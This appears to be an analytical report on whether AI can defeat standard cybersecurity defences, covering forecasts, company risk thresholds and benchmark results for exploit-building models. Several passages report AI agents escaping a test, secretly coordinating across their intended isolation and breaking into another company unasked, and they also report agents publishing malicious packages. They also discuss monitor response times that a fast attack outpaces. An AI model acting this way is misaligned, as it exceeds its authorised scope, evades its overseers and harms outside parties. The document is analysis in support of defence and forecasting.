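# How close AI is to defeating standard cybersecurity defences, and what evidence would settle it

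## What standard defences are and what defeating them would mean

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorised access. It uses security controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. Governments and standards bodies publish lists of the controls they expect a competently run organisation to have. The lists differ in detail but overlap heavily, and "standard defences" means the controls they have in common.

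Until recently, these controls had to stop human attackers, and skilled ones are scarce, expensive and slow. AI models have started to do the same work. An AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps, can look for flaws in software, write a program that exploits one, and then move into a network. Officials, AI companies, forecasters and security practitioners disagree about how soon such agents will get past the defences most organisations rely on. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because they have different events in mind.

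### An ordinary intrusion

A criminal group that wants to copy a mid-sized company's customer records and then encrypt the originals for ransom first needs a way into the company's systems. It may log in with a password that an employee typed into a fake website, or it may use a vulnerability (a flaw in software or configuration) in a server that can be reached from the internet. Patching, which means promptly installing the updates that software makers release, fixes the vulnerabilities that the makers know about. Multi-factor login requires something beyond the password, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

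If the group gets in anyway, it has a foothold, a first position inside the network. This is usually an account with little access, such as a salesperson's, so the group wants an administrator's rights. Least privilege, a control that gives each account only the access its owner's job requires, should stop it here. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, includes a strict version in its plans for guarding its own systems, which it first published in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the company's most valuable files, with the fewest permissions needed, and only after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming their identity with a hardware device.

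The group then has to move from the salesperson's laptop, machine by machine, to the database. Network separation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that one compromised machine cannot connect to all the others. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's aim for its own research clusters is that breaking into one workload should not, by itself, give an attacker access to the internet or to other internal networks.

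The group leaves traces throughout. Endpoint detection software runs on each laptop and server and looks for suspicious behaviour. Monitoring staff read its alerts alongside logs from the rest of the network and decide whether to cut a machine off. Some organisations also add decoys. Anthropic's plans include fake copies of its models, which no honest employee has a reason to touch.

If the group does reach the database, the company can use backups the group cannot access to restore whatever was encrypted, but backups don't help with data the group has already copied.

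An intruder has to get past every control in this chain that lies on its path, so one that holds may be enough to stop it. A demonstration that AI can beat one control therefore doesn't show whether it could also beat the next one.

### Failed controls and missing ones

A control can be in place and well maintained and still fail, for example when an attacker bypasses it through an unknown flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Patching therefore cannot stop an attacker who has an exploit for it, meaning a working method or program that uses the flaw. The later controls still apply, so an attacker who takes over a mail server with a zero-day must still get past them to reach other systems.

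An intruder who has an employee's valid password and behaves much like that employee may set off no alarm, in which case it hardly matters how skilled the people responding to alarms are.

An attacker can also succeed by finishing before anyone acts on the alarm. When OpenAI monitors its own models, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. The teams on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they should pause the activity. A response that meets both targets can therefore take an hour, which is long enough for a forty-minute attack to finish. These targets come from a company that had just tightened its security after its own models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

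AI may not help equally with every part of an attack. Skill at finding flaws does little to help an intruder avoid detection, and an agent that works very fast may be easy to detect. Evidence that AI can defeat one kind of defence is therefore only weak evidence that it can defeat the others.

Many intrusions involve none of the three because the control was never in place. The company may not have turned on multi-factor login, for example, or may have left a server unpatched for a year. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. An attacker with AI may find such gaps faster and in more places, and the damage could be very large. But such a break-in doesn't show whether standard defences would have worked, because the organisation lacked them.

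The line between the two is sometimes blurry. Suppose official guidance gives organisations two weeks to install an urgent patch, but AI lets attackers turn a newly published fix into a working exploit within a day. An organisation that plans to patch on the tenth day and is breached before then has still followed the guidance. This seems to be a real defeat, because the control was in place but was too slow.

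### What the claim leaves open

The claim that AI can evade standard defences can't be tested until it specifies a target and its level of defence, a particular attacker, a success rate and the cost of the attack.

The target causes the most confusion, largely because "hardened" has two meanings. A network is hardened when someone has configured it to good security practice and removed unnecessary access, while a single program is hardened when its makers have built strong protections into it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, its model GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them. The tests therefore showed AI beating the defences inside those two products. They did not show it beating an organisation's defences, because the model had no company network to cross and no monitoring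 staff to get past.

An agent's success rate and its cost per attempt have to be judged together, and for a particular attacker. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent gets into one well-defended company in fifty and that each attempt costs $200. A criminal group that will take any victim can make a thousand attempts for $200,000 and expect about twenty break-ins, at $10,000 each. For that group, the agent evades standard defences. It mostly doesn't for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, because the spy has a 2% chance of success and a failed attempt may put the ministry on its guard.

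The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. This is good practice and covers the attacker and much of the target, but the list doesn't include success rate or price.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, sets a more complete standard for grading how well AI companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company reaches a given grade if it has a 95% chance of holding off an attacker of a stated class who is trying to steal the weights of a leading model in under two months. This standard specifies the attacker, the target, the time limit and the required reliability, and the class of attacker determines the budget. Because the threshold is 95%, a defence that stops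 nine attempts in ten falls short, so an attacker can "defeat" it even though most attempts fail.

### The companies' thresholds

AI developers have written their own definitions, mainly to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The most explicit is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes the obstacles that now keep attackers from working at scale. It would qualify if it could automatically run whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automatically find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model.

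A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, using tools and without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. The safeguards for a Critical model must be in place while it is still in development. Both levels are based on a very high threshold for harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

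The meaning of this wording depends mostly on "hardened", which the thresholds don't define or distinguish from "reasonably hardened". They also don't specify how many systems count as "many". Neither condition mentions a success rate, a budget or going unnoticed. Because meeting either one is enough, a model can qualify on software exploits alone, without being tested against a network or the people monitoring it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical". This was important evidence about finding flaws, but much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary organisation's defences would hold.

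OpenAI's paraphrases loosen the terms further. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI says "High" covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds much like "Critical". *Path to Astra* replaces the condition that no human intervenes with the absence of "a person guiding each step", which seems to allow some help along the way. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

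Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, instead defines its threshold by consequences. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale due to AI. Google does not define "sufficient", "high impact" or "severe scale", so the level depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it. A model might also reach the level without defeating standard defences, for example by helping criminals break into thousands of hospitals with no working controls. A model that occasionally got past excellent defences, at great expense, might still fall short of it.

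Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical". Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns automated research. A separate framework, which Anthropic published to meet a legal requirement, covers cyberattacks and assesses models in tiers.

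Anthropic has, however, drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The scale takes into account what attackers can already do without the model, which the thresholds tend to obscure. SecurityBrief UK reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it yields more than is already widely available, or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because ordinary scanners find it too.

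The three companies measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares with a world without generative AI. OpenAI tracks only harms that would be impossible at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. Anthropic's jailbreak scale compares with whatever is available now, so the measured danger of a given ability shrinks as the ability spreads, even if attacks increase. Two companies could therefore agree on every test result for the same model and still report different amounts of uplift.

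### RAND's classes of attacker

The most useful scale for measuring attackers comes from RAND, an American research institute. RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, as part of its work on protecting AI models from theft. The table gives Dean's summary of the classes.

| Class | Typical attacker | Budget, up to | Time | People and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
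| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Several days | No prior infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Individual professionals and capable groups, attacking opportunistically | $10,000 | Several weeks | Own infrastructure, no inside access |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months | About 10 experienced professionals; major infrastructure or an insider |
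| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, on standard operations | $10 million | A year | About 100 people; state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on top-priority operations | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public |

The classes describe what an attacker brings to an operation. The state of the target and the odds of success have to be specified separately, as they are in Dean's grades. The classes also assume that an attacker has to pay people for their skill. If an agent can do the work of ten experienced professionals for a few hundred dollars, an attacker with an OC1 budget has some of the abilities of OC3, though it still lacks an insider and infrastructure built up over years. This makes it fairly natural to measure uplift by how many classes AI raises an attacker.

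Standard defences were never much of an obstacle to the most capable attackers in the table. Dean judged that in December 2024 even leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably protect their model weights only against OC2, while more established firms like Google could perhaps do so against OC3. The useful question is therefore whether AI lets an OC2 group, with $10,000 and a few weeks, break into a well-run company, since a state agency doing so with AI would be little change.

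One testable version of the claim could therefore be that attackers with the means of OC2, using AI, reach their goal in more than one in twenty attempts against organisations whose standard controls are working and whose staff are watching. The one-in-twenty threshold is 100% minus Dean's 95%, though a different figure would be defensible. The claim was probably already true of OC4 attackers before any of these models existed. It specifies that staff are watching because without them it would describe a test network.

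## When experts expect AI to defeat them

Published forecasts range from a few months away to 2028, but few of them concern the same event. Officials have mostly estimated how AI will change the number and speed of attacks. Company leaders have warned of a disaster, or of how little time is left to prepare for one. Crowd forecasters have put odds on incidents that someone could later confirm. None of these forecasts gives a probability that AI will get past most of the controls a well-run organisation has.

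### What officials mean by "likely"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on defence, has forecast AI's effect on cyber threats more regularly than most. It made assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, each looking about two years ahead. Its analysts express probabilities in words defined by a scale used across British intelligence assessment.

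| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms stand for higher probabilities than ordinary speech suggests. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance. "Unlikely" events should still happen about three times in ten, so a single occurrence is only weak evidence that the analysts were wrong.

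News reports tend to lose the distinctions between probability terms. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure (services such as power, water and hospitals). ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins by saying that the country will "likely" face such AI attacks, and its headline omits "likely". A reader who knows the yardstick would take the agency's estimate as 80–90%, the story's first sentence as 55–75% and the headline as a certainty.

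### The estimates side by side

The oldest forecast in the table below is the NCSC's from January 2024. The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. A June 2026 judgement comes from *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by RUSI, a British defence think tank, on remarks by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The agency's November 2026 judgements come from Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, and Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement in June 2026.

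*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* covers an open letter with more than 100 signatories, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a prediction from an unnamed source. The only numerical forecast is from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools the estimates of many forecasters.

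| Source | Date | Event forecast | Horizon | Probability | Interest in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Two years | Almost certain (95% or more) | Wants organisations to invest in defence |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | To 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Same |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | By 2027 | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Same |
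| Unnamed source in Axios | March 2026 | A large-scale attack | 2026 | None given ("could") | Unknown; had a briefing on coming models |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Final forecast, 2026 | A state-attributed AI attack on infrastructure | Before July 2026 | 4% | Research institute; no product to sell |
| NCSC, via RUSI | June 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | By 2028 | Likely (55–75%) | As for the other NCSC forecasts |
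| Five Eyes | June 2026 | AI transforms both attack and defence | "Months" | None given | Agencies responsible for national cyber defence |
| Open letter, in CBS News | August 2026 | The time to strengthen defences runs out | "Limited window" | None given | Signatories include AI developers and sellers of security tools |
| Amodei, in Franzen | September 2026 | A swarm of agents becomes capable of taking over the internet | 6–12 months | None given ("could") | Runs an AI company; argues for slowing AI development |
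| NCSC, in Martin | November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | By 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | As for the other NCSC forecasts |
| NCSC, in Constantin | November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | By 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Same |

The most frightening forecasts in the table also seem to be the least precise, partly because of who makes them. The NCSC requires its analysts to choose a probability term, while people writing essays or open letters have no such rule. This imprecision means that nobody will be able to score the warnings with the shortest time horizons.

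### More attacks through the same gaps

In May 2025 the NCSC expected AI to make existing methods of intrusion more effective and more common rather than create new ones. It thought the biggest change would probably come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the agency was almost certain that AI would shorten that time. It therefore predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion that do not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, which makes the divide hard to avoid.

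This is close to an official view on whether standard defences will hold. It implies that they will for organisations that keep pace. Keeping pace may take more than having the standard controls, because a patching schedule that was adequate in 2024 may now be too slow.

By November 2026 the agency was more alarmed, but its explanation of the threat had hardly changed. Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (that phrase isn't on the yardstick). According to Martin, Horne said this was because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The agency's incident figures fit this. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods: exploiting an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account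 or exploiting a remote-access service. Even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

The agency also expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". It argues that they own the environment, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what behaviour is acceptable, while an attacker can do none of this from outside. The argument is reasonable for organisations that use this advantage, which the agency warns takes investment and discipline, but it is much less reassuring for a company that has never looked at its own logs.

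According to ABC News, the agency's November assessment was that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. This is harder to square with recent events, because the same officials cite a surge in newly found vulnerabilities as evidence that AI is changing security. Horne noted that the makers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Both judgements can hold if defenders are finding most of the new vulnerabilities and attackers see little reason to look for them while old ones still let them in. But if organisations closed the old ones, as the NCSC asks, attackers would have more reason to look for new ones, and a forecast based on what attackers do now would be a poor guide.

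The judgement that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI has little bearing on standard defences, because those states could already get past them without AI. It is also unclear whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year, which is a big difference in a forecast that looks about two years ahead.

The agency's language has since become stronger. In December 2026 the NCSC published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes AI progress as changing the calculation of risk for every organisation. The agency might now choose higher probabilities than it did in November. The clearest sign would be a revised term on the yardstick, such as a change from "likely" to "highly likely" for the same event and date.

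### "Not years, it is months"

The Five Eyes agencies gave the most widely repeated official timeline in their statement of 22 June 2026. They said that frontier AI models will probably exceed the industry's expectations, "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". That timeline covers the transformation of defence as well as attack. The agencies attach no probability to it, and they don't predict that any particular control will stop working.

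The agencies' advice suggests that they expect the controls to keep working. They ask leaders to reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, strengthen login and access controls, and rehearse their response to a breach. They say these actions are not new. If they thought standard defences were about to fail, they would presumably recommend something else, or at least something more. They do go beyond a routine reminder in one respect, by saying that having controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, since breaches will occur.

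CyberScoop read the statement as a more specific prediction, that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced restricted models would become broadly available to the public within the year. That would be a much better forecast because it could be checked, but it isn't in the text the agencies signed. Their "months" could refer to what the best models can do, what the public can access, or what attackers actually do with the models, and these may be many months apart.

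The open letter of 27 August 2026 also leaves its forecast unclear. Its signatories, who include the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, say they have "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". That sentence doesn't specify how long the window is or what will be true when it closes. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which reposts a summary by Axios, puts the length at "months". The letter could mean that good defences will fail after some date, or that organisations without them will suffer much more. The second reading fits its call for collective action better, since there would be little point in strengthening defences that were going to fail anyway.

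### Amodei's swarm and its critics

The most alarming forecast that gives a date is in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The essay starts from the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Franzen, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

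Amodei worries that, within six to twelve months, a swarm like this could be powerful enough to hijack "the entire internet" and hold it as a lasting botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under one party's control. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His timeframe is for the capability, and he gives no odds that anyone will use it or that agents will act this way on their own, so the absence of such a botnet by the end of September 2027 would not prove him wrong.

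In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), several security practitioners interviewed dismissed the idea. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

What "the entire internet" includes matters a great deal for standard defences, because a botnet can be enormous without including a single well-defended organisation. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, mainly by trying factory-set passwords that their owners had never changed. An AI swarm that did the same to a hundred million devices would be a catastrophe, but it would not have defeated standard defences, because those devices lacked them.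 If "the entire internet" also includes banks and ministries, then Amodei's scenario requires most standard defences to fail, and his forecast is far more radical than anything the NCSC has published.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a more practical objection about cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because the hijacked devices supply the computing power, but a swarm of agents needs AI models and the expensive hardware to run them. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, and an attacker who instead uses a model that anyone can download has to pay for the computing.

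This objection is strong against a swarm that needs an AI model to control every hijacked device. It is weaker if the agents only break in, which is the difficult part, and leave ordinary software to keep control. The computing needed would then grow with the number of new methods of entry, not the number of devices. How well a limit on computing restrains the agents also depends on who controls the computers. OpenAI's agents, for example, were running on the company's own infrastructure when they attacked Hugging Face.

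Other practitioners found a reduced version of the worry more plausible. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thought that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. I think this is the most important version of the scenario because it could reach organisations that have done everything right, since a company that installs updates promptly will do the same with a malicious update from a supplier it trusts. Some evidence suggests that agents will go after such targets. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public store of software components, in May 2026.

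Greg Notch of Expel, which monitors other companies' networks for intruders, called the swarm "far-fetched" and said such predictions skip the steps between the concept and reality. His complaint is fair, since Amodei gave few specifics. Sabin adds that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off, whereas customers get models with the filters on. This difference matters less if attackers can use models without safeguards, and Anthropic has seen some attackers switch to open-source models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

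Commercial interest doesn't easily explain this split. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and a frightening forecast helps his case, but a slowdown would also restrain his own company. Sam Altman, who runs its main rival, largely agreed with him within hours. The practitioners on both sides mostly work for companies that sell security products or services, which could gain from public fear of AI attacks. The split may instead come from what each side usually sees. Amodei sees unreleased models and how quickly they improve, while the practitioners mostly see the attacks that reach their customers.

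### Odds from a forecasting crowd

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final estimate was a 4% chance of a state-attributed AI attack on infrastructure before July 2026. The NCSC's estimate for AI-powered malware in an attack on British infrastructure was 80–90%. The two estimates could easily both be right, even though they seem to disagree sharply.

For RAND's event to occur, a state had to attack infrastructure with AI, someone had to discover that AI was involved, and someone had to attribute the attack to that state, all within the same short period. As an invented example, if the chance of the attack was 40%, the chance of discovering AI's role in it was 50%, and the chance of attributing it in time was 20%, the chance of all three was 4%. A crowd that answered 4% could therefore have put the chance of a state attack with AI at 40%. The NCSC's event has a later deadline, includes criminals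 as well as states, and doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker.

Other panels have forecast consequences instead of incidents. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts about losses from cybercrime if AI progresses slowly or rapidly, and about the odds of a major harm caused by AI. Losses are a poor measure of whether defences work, because much of cybercrime is fraud in which a victim is persuaded to send money and no one breaks into a network. If AI made such fraud twice as effective, losses would rise sharply even with every company's defences intact.

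### An event nobody has forecast

If a criminal group broke into a water company through a server the company had left unpatched for a year, then encrypted its computers with AI-written malware, the attack would fulfil the NCSC's "highly likely" forecast for 2028 even though no standard defence had failed. If a small group with $10,000 instead used an AI agent to attack well-run law firms, with working controls and staff on watch, and got into one in ten, it would meet the test proposed earlier for defeating standard defences, which requires success in more than one attempt in twenty. Yet this would not, by itself, fulfil any of the dated forecasts about infrastructure, states or a takeover of the internet.

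A few forecasts come closer than the rest to predicting that AI will defeat defences. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027. This estimate is about the strength of defences relative to attackers, but it sets no threshold for "more vulnerable" and applies only if defences lag or stay as they are. An unpublished Anthropic post that Axios quoted in March 2026 predicted a wave of models able to exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". That is a claim about defenders losing, but it covers only the exploitation of flaws, and the quoted passage gives no date for this.

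The forecasters' expectations for well-run organisations therefore have to be inferred, which risks misstating their views. The NCSC appears to think such organisations will mostly hold out to 2028 if they speed up. Amodei appears to think they might not hold out past September 2027, on the broader reading of "the entire internet". The two disagree, but less than the headlines suggest, since both expect organisations with weak defences to suffer badly in the meantime.

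### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In January 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, a period that has now ended. Its 2025 annual review counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Their impact was high too. According to Constantin, Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of the attack it suffered in 2025 at around £196 million, and the NCSC linked that attack to weak growth across the economy.

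The forecast was about increases caused by AI, however, and these counts don't separate AI's contribution from other causes. The rise from 89 to 204 was also a poor guide to the next year. In the year to August 2026, when AI models were far more capable, the agency rated only 80 incidents as nationally significant. Better defences, luck or a change in what victims report could each explain some of the fall.

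The deadline for RAND's 4% forecast has also passed, and the event did not happen. This is only weak evidence of the crowd's skill. Someone who had said 20% would have given the actual outcome an 80% chance, compared with the crowd's 96%, so the result favours the crowd by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. It would take many such questions to show whose judgement is better.

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. About fourteen months later, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had used an unknown flaw to escape their test and had broken into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. This looks very much like the kind of attack the agency thought unlikely. However, no criminal or spy was behind it, and the agents had a leading AI company's computing power. I think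 the incident therefore doesn't refute the forecast about attackers, which was mainly about their dependence on skilled people. But the forecast seems to have been too cautious about what the technology could do.

The agency's forecast still wasn't absurdly wrong, because "unlikely" left a chance of about 30%. If a rival forecaster had put the chance at 80%, the incident would favour the rival by 2.7 to 1, which is some evidence but far from decisive. The agency had also partly allowed for surprises by writing that "technical surprise is likely", which on its own yardstick means a 55–75% chance of something it had not foreseen.

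The agency's predictions about the spread of AI tools have been more accurate. In May 2025 it thought it highly likely that a wider range of attackers would gain AI-enabled tools. On 24 November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) links the rise to freely available attack software and cheap open models. So far, the agency has been more reliable when it predicted that existing trends would continue than when it predicted what AI would not yet be able to do. The sample is tiny, but it is some reason to give less weight to official reassurance about the next two years than to official warnings.

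The vaguer predictions are much harder to grade. A source told Axios in March that a large-scale attack could hit in 2026. The year has a few weeks left, but the prediction doesn't define "large-scale", so people will disagree about the result. The Five Eyes agencies gave their timescale in June as "months". In early November British officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise, which might be the start of what the agencies predicted or just an increase in ordinary attacks with new tools. Amodei's prediction covers March to September 2027.

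## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws

The NCSC expected AI to change attacks most by helping attackers find and exploit flaws. Patching doesn't protect against a zero-day, so the attacker's progress depends on the other controls.

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, even after an attacker has taken control of it. Like network separation and monitoring, it can work without anyone knowing about the flaw in advance. How far an attacker gets with a zero-day therefore depends on which program has the flaw and which defences surround it.

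### From a suspected flaw to useful access

An attacker usually starts by suspecting that some piece of code mishandles unusual input. Many suspicions are wrong, so the attacker next tries to make the program misbehave on demand, often by crashing it. A crash only stops the program. To turn it into an exploit, the attacker has to gain enough control of the program's memory to make it run new instructions, and modern software has protections against this. The new instructions have only the program's permissions. If the program runs in a sandbox, the attacker needs a way out, and perhaps another flaw to gain administrator rights. The exploit must also work on victims' machines, whose software versions, settings and workload differ from those on the attacker's.

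ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures the middle of this process. The agent receives a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, along with the source code and the patch. The agent earns credit at 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running its own instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got full marks on all 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

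OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different known flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and OpenAI says it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

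Results were more uneven on Sandbox Bench, another internal test. Its 22 challenges are built on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses as a first layer of containment around its own systems. Astra beat 10 of the 22 and Sol beat one, and all but one of the flaws found were zero-days. Astra succeeded against 4 of 5 runtimes (programs that execute other code), but only 5 of 14 parsers (which read files) and 1 of 3 proxies (which control traffic leaving a network). The numbers are small, but success still seems to depend heavily on the type of target.

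OpenAI supplied the source code in these tests. Attackers have it for open-source software but usually not for commercial products, though lacking it may now matter less than it used to. On SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out how compiled programs behave without their source, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges within four tries, against 68.7% for Sol. However, SRE-Bench doesn't test whether a model can break into those programs.

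### FrontierCyber

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports a test on real products. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that Irregular can verify, such as gaining a particular kind of access. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or prepare a route for the model to find. It sorts the 226 challenges by how difficult it expects them to be.

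| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor. Irregular also estimates that each success cost roughly a third as much, assuming the same price per token (the unit of text developers charge by). But we can't tell from a ratio whether the cost fits an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget.

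Some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so the 86 successes should not all be counted as zero-days. Exploiting a known flaw takes a different skill from finding a new one, and prompt patching would often prevent it.

The difficulty labels were also poor predictors of success. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. However, Astra failed all seven Elite challenges. It would have had only about a 3% chance of doing so if they were as difficult for it as Hard ones, so the result is good evidence that they are harder. It is weak evidence that Astra can't solve them, because even with a true success rate of one in five, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

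Irregular's case studies show how much zero-days vary in value. In one, Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and ran its own code inside the affected process, which is a difficult part of the attack. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for this test. On an ordinary computer, the sandbox would have confined that code, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to escape.

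A flaw in a widely used open-source database was much more useful to an attacker. It let Astra run commands and read data with the full permissions of the database server. An attacker must be able to reach the server over a network to use the flaw, so if a company keeps its databases off the internet, the attacker would first have to break in somewhere else. Astra also found that an app with permission to read text messages on a phone could alter or delete them. This vulnerability is real, but it would hardly help anyone break into a company.

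Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### The evidence behind the "Critical" finding

OpenAI had rated its earlier models "High". In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had.

The most direct evidence came from tests of Astra on widely used products. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research.

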